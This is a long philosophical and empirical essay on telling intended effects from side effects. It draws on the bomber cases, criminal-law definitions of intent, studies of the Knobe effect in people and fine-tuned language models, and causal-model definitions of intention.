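The philosopher Michael Bratman was more interested in the pilots' psychology than in the ethics. In a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he says that one can accept the difference between the bombers without thinking that it carries much moral weight. *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) and his later work treat intentions as parts of plans. An intention gives the agent further problems to solve, rules out conflicting plans, and guides the agent's efforts. For example, someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to get to the airport, can't also accept a dinner invitation for that evening, and will look for another flight if the airline cancels hers.

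The first difference is in what each bomber has to plan. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he'll want to know when lessons start and which bombs will bring down the school's roof. The strategic bomber has to ask the same sort of questions about the factory. He may look up the school's timetable too, but only if he hopes to strike when the building is empty.

Now suppose headquarters suggests a feint the day before, which would frighten the enemy into evacuating the area around the school. The terror bomber has to oppose the feint because it conflicts with his plan, but the strategic bomber can support it as long as the factory stays where it is.

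Their efforts during the raid differ as well. If the children have moved to a building across the river, the terror bomber will change course when he sees this from the air, while the strategic bomber will fly on to the factory. And if the strategic bomber's bomb misses the factory and hits the school, he'll have to make another pass at the factory, although all the deaths he expected have already happened.

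The strategic bomber in Bratman's story worries a lot about the children, but all three marks would give the same result if he had never thought about them. So the marks don't measure how much someone cares, and an agent without feelings can meet them. Bratman denies that the strategic bomber intends to kill the children, but leaves open whether he kills them "intentionally". Ordinary speakers often use the two expressions differently, and their moral opinion of the act affects which one they choose.

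In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the usual story leaves out what the pilots believe. If both think that either raid would weaken the enemy, the terror bomber has chosen to aim at children when he could have aimed at a factory, and we can condemn that choice without the doctrine of double effect. If each believes that only his own plan would work, the strategic bomber might have bombed the school himself had he shared the other pilot's beliefs, and it's hard to see why he is any better.

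This seems to me a fair objection to using the bombers as evidence for the doctrine, and a weak one against the distinction itself.

 Whatever the pilots believe about each other's plans, only one of them would follow the children across the river.

### The closeness problem

Bennett invented a clever defence for the terror bomber, though he didn't believe it. The bomber needs the enemy to believe that the children are dead, but he doesn't need the children to be dead. His plan would work just as well if they only seemed dead until the war was over. So he can say that he intends them to seem dead and merely foresees that they will die. Bennett later called the result crazy, but he thought it showed that the idea of "intending something as a means" was too loose to base much moral judgment on.

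Philippa Foot had already raised the same difficulty with a story that *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes. A fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while flood water rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to use it and then say that they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Still, she admitted that defenders of double effect would struggle to say how close a harm has to be to what we aim at before it counts as part of the aim.

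*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (FitzPatrick, 2006) argues that the bomber intends to kill the children because killing them is how he means to make them seem dead, which he wants in order to lower morale. He has no special bombs that only knock people out. He would have welcomed a miracle that saved them, but this shows only that killing them was not his end, and it was still one of his means.

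This quick answer doesn't deal with the cave, because the explorers don't blow the man up by killing him. The bomber can also say that he intended only to hit the children hard enough to make them look dead. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), McMahan also warns that if the bomber kills in order to make people seem dead, someone who shoots an attacker may likewise kill in order to stop him. The attacker's death would then be an intended means, although Aquinas wanted to permit killing in this case.

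Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether harm comes to them as a result. Quinn called this direct agency. The terror bomber uses the children in this way and the explorers use the fat man, whether or not they strictly intend a death. The strategic bomber has no use for the children. Quinn thought direct agency needs a stronger justification, not that it is always wrong.

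Fischer and colleagues reply with a story in which Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, so he lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse to get him to leave. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam in something for Jack's own purposes and violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam died as a result. This meets Quinn's definition, although Jack hardly aimed at anything evil.

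One repair is to require that the harm come from precisely the part of the plan that was useful. This clears Jack, because he needed Sam out of the library and it was the drive that killed Sam. But it also wrongly clears the terror bomber, who needed only the appearance of death. A simpler repair is to require that the agent foresee the harm, as traditional versions of double effect do. This clears Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die, but not the bomber.

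With that repair, Quinn has a good account of what is wrong with using people. But it sets aside whether the deaths were intended, so an observer can't use it to work out which effects an agent was aiming at. It also changes some familiar verdicts. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends has deliberately used his own body, so his death no longer looks like a mere side effect.

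FitzPatrick keeps the original question and tries to say what "too close" means. An agent can intend one thing without intending another that it merely causes, but not if he knows that the first constitutes the second. For example, he can intend to destroy a factory without intending the deaths this causes nearby, because the deaths are separate events. But he can't intend to blow a man to bits without intending his death, because he knows that being blown to bits constitutes the man's death.

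This gives the right answer about the cave and a reason for it. The bomber is a harder case, since some of his victims will die hours later, and one could say that their injuries caused their deaths. This wouldn't help him much, because he plainly intended the injuries, which are grave harms in themselves. The problem of self-defence remains, at least when the defender uses a weapon that leaves no chance of survival. FitzPatrick doesn't claim to remove every grey area, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution to the problem has emerged.

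Part of the difficulty may be that people use the word "intend" both to predict what someone will do and to decide how much to blame them. Suppose the dynamite throws the fat man clear and he survives. The explorers will climb out, probably with great relief, and nobody will try to kill him. By Bratman's marks they never intended his death, so an observer who wants to predict their actions should describe their aim narrowly, as clearing the exit. Someone deciding how much to blame them has good reason not to let them describe it so narrowly. An account of closeness is useful for assigning blame, but it can mislead an observer who uses it for prediction.

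### Intention in criminal law

Courts have to decide these questions even though philosophers disagree about them, and they take much of their vocabulary from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. Bentham calls a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it was not one of those causes.

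Bentham's example is Sir Walter Tyrrel, who killed King William II with an arrow while out hunting. If Tyrrel shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly and "ultimately" intentional. If he did it to rob the body, the death was still directly intentional, but only "mediately", as a means to the robbery. If he was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was obliquely intentional.

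The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have adapted, makes a similar distinction. A person causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates the second category with a case like the strategic bomber's, in which a campaigner against child labour blows up a factory, practically certain that the night guard will die but wishing that he wouldn't.

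Probability matters for knowledge but not for purpose. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, reviews the law on this point and gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits, he has killed on purpose, because otherwise people could take long shots with impunity. The means to an end also count as directly intended. For example, an English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

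English judges had more trouble with side effects. In one case from the 1970s, a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each took a different view of how likely the harm had to seem to her.

The Lords settled on a stricter rule in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing the boy. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter, because the judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Where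 a defendant may not have desired the harm, a jury can find that he intended it only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he knew it was.

| State of mind about a death | Bentham | Model Penal Code | English murder law after *Woollin* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants it for its own sake | Directly and ultimately intentional | Purposely | Intended |
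| Wants it as a means | Directly and mediately intentional | Purposely | Intended |
| Has no use for it but is sure it will follow | Obliquely intentional | Knowingly | Jury may find it intended |
| Has no use for it but thinks it likely | Obliquely intentional | At most recklessly | Not intended |

In the third row, the law departs from the definitions that philosophers use. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said that under the rule a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". Yet under the rule's wording, jurors are "entitled" to find intention, which seems to leave them free not to. Some freedom is useful in cases like one that Ashton repeats from the lawyer J. C. Smith, in which a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause terrible injuries but that the fire would kill the child. Smith wanted an explicit exception for people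 whose purpose is to prevent the kind of harm they foresee.

A terrorist whose bomb kills a disposal expert may be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder, because he couldn't be virtually certain that anyone would be near it. Lord Steyn accepted this, noting that a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter. The rule is the courts' choice about which killers to call murderers rather than a discovery about what people aim at.

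### The purpose of a system

Institutions also have effects that nobody admits to wanting. The management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim for these was that the purpose of a system is what it does. He meant it as a better starting point than assuming good intentions, and people often quote it when an institution keeps failing at its official task.

Scott Alexander attacked the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure all of them and falls short because cancer is hard to cure, but the maxim implies that its purpose is to cure two thirds. The maxim also implies that one purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide, which is a side effect of running them.

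His better argument is in a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title uses the maxim's initials. A purpose ought to help us predict behaviour. If someone offers the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it will probably adopt it. If the cure rate is about to reach 70%, no administrator will suggest making a good surgeon perform worse to bring it back down to 66%. We would predict both reactions if the hospital's purpose were to cure as many patients as possible, but neither if it were to cure two thirds of them. This is the third of Bratman's marks applied to an organisation, since nobody at the hospital adjusts what they do to keep the cure rate at 66%.

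Alexander's readers offered at least half a dozen defences, several of which replace the maxim with a different claim. The best starts from Beer's work as a consultant. Managers would tell him year after year what a scheme was for while it did something different. At some point they know what the scheme does and have chosen to continue it, so appealing to what they had hoped no longer helps them much. One reader passed on a joke about a man who kept replacing his outdoor cats from the animal shelter after coyotes ate them, until his neighbour remarked that he seemed to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

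The joke works because the man accepts that he is feeding coyotes but clearly doesn't want to. In Bentham's terms the result is obliquely intentional, and the man can fairly be held responsible for it, but he won't start leaving the cats out at dusk to make sure the coyotes find them. So this defence justifies blaming managers for effects they knowingly keep producing, but it doesn't justify the word "purpose", which suggests that they would be sorry if the effects stopped.

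Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, borrowed a test from double effect: if the system could do the good without the bad, would it happily switch? Alexander liked the test but pointed out that an institution may have no single answer. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors and junior staff would make the switch, but the chief executive wouldn't. What the charity does now is a compromise between them. Alexander says that in San Francisco, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others fight to stop the police forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it claims to do, but together they prolong homelessness, which neither wants.

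Beer's maxim is good advice about evidence, since a mission statement is a poor guide to what an institution will do next. But if the maxim defined purpose, nothing an institution did could count as a failure or a side effect, and an observer needs both ideas to predict which effects the people in charge will defend.

### What an observer can look for

To tell an intended effect from a side effect, an observer needs to see the agent respond to a change. If a pilot has flown only one raid, the observer has very little evidence of which effects the pilot intended.

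The response that best shows an effect was intended is an adjustment that secures it. If the household switches to bottled water and the man at the pump starts poisoning the bottles, he wasn't just doing his job. Agents rarely spend effort on effects they have no use for, so even one adjustment that takes effort is strong evidence. But the observer has to check what else the adjustment achieves. If the children and the factory have both moved to the same place across the river, a pilot who follows them there may be following the factory.

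Attempts to reduce an effect suggest that the agent foresaw it but did not intend it, though this evidence is less reliable. A surgeon makes the smallest cut she can, even though she intends the cut as her means of reaching the tumour. An agent who does nothing to reduce a harm may not care about it, like a strategic bomber who never thinks about the school. Gestures that take little effort are also easy to fake. We learn more from whether the agent would eliminate the effect if it could still reach its goal, and from what it would give up to do so.

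The observer can also prevent the effect and see whether the agent carries on, which turns Bennett's question into an experiment. The change has to prevent the deaths without protecting the factory, and the pilots have to know about it, because a terror bomber who thinks the school is full will bomb even if it is empty. If the children are evacuated and the evacuation is announced on the radio, the strategic bomber should still fly but the terror bomber should not.

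The experiment can still miss an intention if the agent has two sufficient reasons. A third pilot might want both to destroy the factory and to kill the children, and be willing to fly for either reason alone. If the school is empty, he still flies, just like the strategic bomber. To discover that the children were also a target, the observer would have to return them to the school, move the factory and see whether he still flies.

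## How people judge whether a side effect was intentional

Bratman left open whether the strategic bomber kills the children "intentionally". In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) studied how ordinary speakers use the word by questioning 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two stories about the chairman of a company's board.

In the first story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. Of those who read the first story, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally,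 while only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

The chairman seems to have the same attitude in both stories. He wants the profit, he knows about the side effect, and he would start the programme with or without it. In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe now thought that conclusion was too hasty.

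To check that the result wasn't peculiar to companies and pollution, Knobe asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

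### How widely the asymmetry holds

Philosophers call this asymmetry the Knobe effect, and it has held up in far larger tests than the original. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people in dozens of places. On a scale from 1 to 7, people on average rated the harm 5.34 for intentionality and the help 2.17. Relative to the spread of answers, this gap was somewhat bigger than Knobe's. The difference was statistically significant in 95% of the samples, though its size varied a good deal among them.

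Both of those studies used whoever was available. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, asked a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. The story people read explained nearly all the variation in their answers. Personality made no detectable difference, but first-generation immigrants were about 10 percentage points less likely than natives to call the harm intentional and about 11 points more likely to call the help intentional. Managers showed a stronger asymmetry than other people, which one would not expect if they were defending the chairman.

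The effect isn't universal. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, told a similar story about a leader who approves a farming policy for profit. In villages in Samoa and Vanuatu, where the leader was a high chief, the pattern tended to reverse. Many people there gave the same answer to both versions. Of the Samoans who didn't, 73% said the chief had helped intentionally but had not harmed intentionally.

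The chief's rank seems to matter more than his title. When the story was about a commoner, the share of Samoans who called the help intentional fell from 92% to 42%, while their answers about harm barely changed. Americans who read about a "High Chief" answered much as they did about a chief executive. But when the agent was an ordinary co-worker, only about half of Americans called the harm intentional. Some of the groups were tiny (one had 12 people), so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

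Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, found no asymmetry among 416 Iranian students, using 16 different stories. With 26 students per story, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect found in Germany. The stories or the students may explain the different result. Either way, an explanation of the Knobe effect has to allow for cases where it shrinks, disappears or reverses.

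### Four explanations

Knobe himself thinks that moral judgement is part of how we apply the concept of intentional action. Whether we say the chairman brought about the effect intentionally depends partly on whether the effect is bad, so we don't first settle what was in his mind and then judge him.

Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposed that people judge a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost. The chairman accepts harm to the environment as a cost of his profit, and we think of people as incurring costs intentionally. Helping the environment is not a cost to him. Machery's best evidence comes from a case with no moral content. A man orders the largest smoothie in the shop and learns that it now costs a dollar more. He says he doesn't care and just wants the biggest one. Nearly everyone agrees that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If the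 large smoothie instead comes in a free commemorative cup that he doesn't care about, fewer than half say he got the cup intentionally.

So an effect needn't be immoral for people to call it intentional. But Ron Mallon, also in 2008, found the asymmetry in stories where the agent wouldn't regard the bad effect as a cost, which Machery's account has trouble explaining. Paying a dollar is also an odd side effect, since the man gets his drink by handing over the money.

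On the third account, people call a side effect intentional because the agent has broken a norm. If you know that an action will break a rule and do it anyway, you have in a sense decided to break the rule, whereas you can comply with one without thinking about it. A story by Knobe, set in Nazi Germany, provides a test. An executive reorganises his company to increase profits, knowing that the change will violate a law meant to identify people for the concentration camps, and he doesn't care. Most people say he violated the law intentionally. In a version where the change complies with the law, most say he didn't comply intentionally. Violating this law was good, so the broken rule can explain these answers but the badness of the effect can't. Knobe replies that people may react to the violation before they consider whether the law deserved obedience.

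A fourth group of researchers think that people have a neutral concept of intentional action but misapply it because they want to blame the chairman. The link between blame and intentionality fits this explanation, but it fits Knobe's view equally well. The Nazi story counts against their explanation, since few people want to blame the executive for breaking that law. So does a result that Robbins and colleagues cite, in which people whose brain damage had blunted their emotional responses still showed the asymmetry. That result is stronger evidence against the idea that emotional blame causes the error than against the idea that unemotional blame does. People in Germany also blamed the chairman without calling the harm intentional. The 110 who said he had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6.

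The South Pacific results favour the explanations based on blame or norms over the one based on costs. A chief who damages the crops for profit has accepted the same cost as an American executive, but villagers may not think it is their place to find fault with him.

The effect is also hard to explain through the word "intentionally" alone, because researchers have found similar asymmetries when they ask whether the chairman *decided* to affect the environment, whether he *desired* the effect, and even whether he *knew* about it, although the vice-president tells him in both stories. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) contrast explanations made for one kind of judgement with more general ones, and norms seem to me the best general candidate. People compare what the agent did with what he should have done, and this affects how they describe much of his state of mind. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues argue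 that there is almost certainly no single true explanation, because the effect varies between groups. That doesn't follow, since one mechanism would produce varied answers if people differed about which norms apply.

### "Intentionally" and "intended"

Ordinary speakers don't treat everything a person does intentionally as something the person intended to do. The philosopher Hugh McCann noted in 2005 that many people who say an agent like the chairman did the harm intentionally deny that it was his intention to do it.

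Some of the gap may come from how experimenters ask the question. According to Knobe's reply to them, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted his data but doubted how much people's use of the word "intentionally" reveals. If the only options are yes and no, "no, he didn't harm the environment intentionally" sounds like an excuse. In 2010, Steve Guglielmo and Malle tested a similar idea by offering people several descriptions of what the chairman did. People rarely chose the description in which he harmed the environment intentionally, and preferred to say that he harmed it knowingly.

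This is strong evidence against the idea that most people think the chairman was aiming at the harm. It suggests that many of the 82% chose "intentionally" because it was the closest available word for something like Bentham's oblique intention. It doesn't explain the asymmetry, since the chairman also acts knowingly in the version where he helps the environment, and people still don't say he helped it intentionally.

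### Means and side effects on the trolley tracks

When people judge Knobe's stories, their moral opinions affect what they call intentional. What people think was intended also affects their moral opinions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) imagine that you raise your hand and hit someone who has just stood up. You are more to blame if you raised it to hit her than if you raised it because you were eager to answer a question.

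Psychologists have mostly used trolley problems to study how people judge side effects. In these problems, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one other person. Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman, John Mikhail and others asked thousands of people in 2007 whether the act was permissible, and Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The first two rows of the table form one pair, and the last two form another.

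| How the one person dies | Role of the death or impact | Permissible, 2007 | Permissible, replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The train turns onto a side track where he is standing | Side effect | 89% | 71% |
| Someone pushes him in front of the train to stop it | Means | 11% | 17% |
| The train turns onto a loop, where a heavy object stops it and he is in front of the object | Side effect | 72% | 64% |
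| The train turns onto a loop, where his own body stops it | Means | 56% | 53% |

The large difference in the first pair can't be attributed to the principle of double effect alone, because the actions also differ. One person turns a train and the other shoves a man to his death with his hands. The loops are a much fairer comparison, because the agent does the same thing in both and one person dies either way. In the replication, the difference was 54 percentage points for the first pair and 11 for the loops. So people do distinguish means from side effects, but the distinction explains only a small part of their reluctance to push the man.

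In addition to the trolley evidence, *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, by Ziano, Wang and colleagues, replicated an older finding that people judge an action less harshly if it causes harm as a by-product than if it causes the harm directly.

These experiments ask what is permissible, though, and leave the researcher to guess what people thought the agent intended.

### Deleting effects from a plan

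Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a computer model that first infers what the agent intended, then uses that to predict the moral judgement. The model represents the agent's decision as a diagram of the available choices, the events each choice would cause, and the value of the outcomes the agent cares about. It finds the choice with the highest expected value, then deletes effects from the diagram and calculates the best choice again. The intended effects are those in the smallest sets whose deletion would change the choice.

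If each life counts for 1, throwing the switch in the ordinary side-track case saves five people and kills one, for a total of 4 minus a tiny amount for the effort of acting. If we delete the one death, the total rises by 1 and the agent still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If we delete the saving of the five, only the death is left and the agent does nothing, so saving them was intended.

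On the loop, the trolley will come round and hit the five unless it hits the man first, so an agent who throws the switch to save them intends to hit him. But the agent would still throw the switch if the man were hit and survived, so on this model the agent does not intend his death. The case resembles that of Bennett's bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him, and suggest that the intention to *hit* him could explain why people approve of throwing the switch less on the loop than on the side track.

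Suppose a pilot would bomb either to destroy a factory or to kill the children. He would still bomb if one of those effects were deleted, but not if both were. Deleting effects in sets, rather than one at a time, therefore correctly identifies both as intended.

An observer doesn't usually know what the agent values, so the model also includes a version of inverse planning. It starts with a small probability that the agent wants people dead, and about even odds that he values loved ones more than strangers. Suppose Hank diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two. Nobody who valued all lives would do this, so the probability that he wanted to kill the two goes up. It goes up much less if the person on the main track is his brother, because Hank may have just wanted to save him.

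Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 100 people, who read about 11 arrangements of one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on the two tracks. They said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill those on the side track, whether he threw it in order to spare those on the main track, and whether throwing it was permissible. They also placed him on a scale between valuing all lives equally and valuing only loved ones. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with their average answers. Its judgements of permissibility gave 80% of the weight to whether Hank intended harm and 20% to how many lives he saved or lost.

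The fit is impressive, but the researchers tuned the model's settings to the same answers. More importantly, all 11 arrangements were plain side tracks, so killing was never a means to anything, and Hank could only have intended a death by wanting it. The correlation therefore supports the part of the model that infers what people value, but is little evidence that people separate means from side effects by deleting them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues support that claim with earlier findings about the loop, which the model matches only in direction.

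The model also doesn't reproduce the Knobe effect. In both the harm and the help case, the chairman would start his programme even without the effect on the environment, so under the model he intends neither effect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues follow Bratman in saying that an agent brings about foreseen effects "intentionally" even when he doesn't intend them. On that usage the chairman helps the environment intentionally, which most people deny. Neither of the model's two categories therefore matches the everyday meaning of "intentionally". This mismatch is an advantage if the aim is to predict what the chairman will do next.

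### Whether language models share the asymmetry

Language models learn from human writing, so we might expect them to share this habit. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave small open models 80 stories like Knobe's and asked them to rate how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and answer as people prefer. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

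| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated some of the same stories showed a gap of 3.15. The asymmetry in the fine-tuned models is large and consistent enough that I believe it's real, but I'm less sure that fine-tuning created it. Before fine-tuning, the models gave middling ratings to everything, which would also happen if the prompt had failed to get them to judge the story.

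Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the activity at a single layer of each of the three smaller models with activity from the version before fine-tuning. At the best layer, the gap nearly disappeared. They conclude that the bias sits in particular layers and can be removed cleanly. But the swap may have removed part of the model's ability to judge. General test scores held up on average, though Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell by nearly 10 percentage points. The models are also small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

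### Getting at the agent's actual aim

To learn an agent's goal, it is better to ask people, or a language model, what the agent was trying to achieve than whether it did something intentionally. Answers to the second question depend partly on the agent's goal, but also on whether the effect was bad, whether it broke a rule, and who the agent was. Whether the agent acted knowingly should be a separate question, so that the word "intentionally" doesn't have to cover both goals and knowledge.

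The asymmetry contains a little real evidence. Suppose 80% of chairmen care about the environment, and that 30% of those would start a harmful programme anyway, while all the indifferent ones would. Seeing a chairman start it raises the probability that he is indifferent from 20% to 45%. All of them would start a programme that helps the environment, so seeing a chairman do that leaves the probability at 20%. Knobe's chairman announces his indifference in both stories, so this can explain the different answers only if people don't fully believe him. Starting the harmful programme is also only evidence about what he is willing to accept. To find out whether he wants the damage, the vice-president could apply Sargeant's test and offer him an equally profitable programme that does none.

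## Defining intention with causal models

Bennett's question about the two bombers works only if we imagine the raid without the deaths and whatever they would have caused, but otherwise unchanged. With a causal model, we can calculate what would happen in that case. Computer scientists have used such models to define intention, partly to apply the word to machines without first settling whether machines have minds.

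### Variables, arrows and interventions

A structural causal model is a list of variables with equations that relate them. Exogenous variables, which might include the weather, take their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. A full set of exogenous values is called a setting. Given the setting and what the agent does, the equations determine everything else.

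Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Let D be 1 if Bob lights the fire and 0 if he doesn't. Let I be 1 if the insurer pays, and C be 1 if the car burns. If the payout is worth 10 to Bob and lighting the fire costs him 1, the equations are

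I = D

C = D

U = 10 × I − D

where U is Bob's utility, a score for how much he values the result.

An influence diagram shows the same thing in a picture. Decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds, and all other variables are circles, called chance nodes even when they aren't random. An arrow runs from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. An arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. In Bob's diagram, arrows run from D to I, C and U, and from I to U. No arrow leaves C, because Bob doesn't care about Alice's car.

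*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out three kinds of question, each needing a stronger model than the last. The first is about prediction, as when a neighbour who sees the burnt garage can infer that the car has gone too. The second is about interventions, such as what happens if someone tows the car away before the fire. The third is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the car would have survived if Bob had stayed in bed.

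An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, so its effects spread only forwards along the arrows. If we learn that Alice's car is intact, we should conclude that there was no fire. If we instead keep the car intact by setting C to 0, there is still a fire and Bob still gets his money. Answering Bennett's question requires an intervention of this kind.

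### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward and colleagues' basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. The table applies this to Bob.

| What we guarantee | Bob's utility if he burns the garage | Bob's utility if he refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The payout | 9 | 10 |
| The destruction of the car | 9 | 0 |

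If the payout were guaranteed, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended the payout. Guaranteeing the car's destruction would not make refraining more attractive, so he didn't intend the destruction.

Suppose we change one equation so that the insurer pays only if the fire is fierce enough to destroy a car parked outside (I = C). If we guarantee the car's destruction, the payout follows, and refraining is worth 10. Bob now intends to destroy the car, although he has nothing against Alice and does the same thing as before. The test therefore counts means as intended whether or not the agent likes them.

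The meaning of a guarantee is less clear outside the model. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, asks whether an agent should get the full value of an insurance payout in an impossible world where nothing was destroyed. If the insurer paid Bob by mistake, he may have to return the money. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more generally that using one symbol for both an operation on a model and an action in the world can hide such problems.

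### Why the definitions use sets of outcomes

The basic test fails when an agent has more than one reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, so planting the bomb is worth 100, leaving aside the risk of prison. If only Rufus's death is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 50, so Louis still plants the bomb. He also plants it if only Sibella's death is guaranteed. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore wrongly imply that he intended neither.

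Like the 2015 model of trolley judgements, their definition therefore tests outcomes in groups. An agent who does a intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions. First,

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as under a)

where EU is expected utility, the average weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and the maximum is over a chosen list of alternative actions a′. Second, O′ must be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails for every smaller set inside it.

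If we guarantee both deaths, doing nothing is worth 100 to Louis, so the pair satisfies the inequality and he intended both. The minimality condition keeps bystanders' deaths from counting as intended. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, the pair still satisfies the inequality, but so does Rufus's death alone. The pair is therefore not minimal, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

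An outcome is intended if it belongs to at least one such set. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so that donating is worth 7. Keeping the money is worth 4 if one benefit is guaranteed and 8 if any two are, so it takes two guaranteed benefits to make keeping the money at least as good as donating. Every benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intended all three. She did not intend to receive the newsletter that follows her donation, because it belongs to no minimal set.

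These searches grow quickly, since twenty outcomes form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is harder than the well-known hard problems that programmers usually worry about. They expect the problem to be manageable in practice because few outcomes matter to any one choice.

### The choice of alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that comparing an action with everything else the agent could have done can give the wrong answer about what the agent intended. Suppose Daniel can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs him 1 to run. He picks the first, which is worth 8, over the second, which is worth 6. If five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the second programme would be worth 9, because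 he would get its five clinics as well. The schools pass the test alone and the clinics don't, so Daniel seems not to have intended to support any clinics. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to support both the schools and the clinics.

To identify what an agent intended, we sometimes have to compare his action with more than doing nothing. Suppose a man can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of either rescue subtracts 1. He saves George, which is worth 9, because saving Tom and Jim is worth only 8.5. If we compare this only with walking away, we find that he acted in order to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, we find that he acted in order to keep his shoes dry as well, since he would have preferred that rescue if the shoes were safe.

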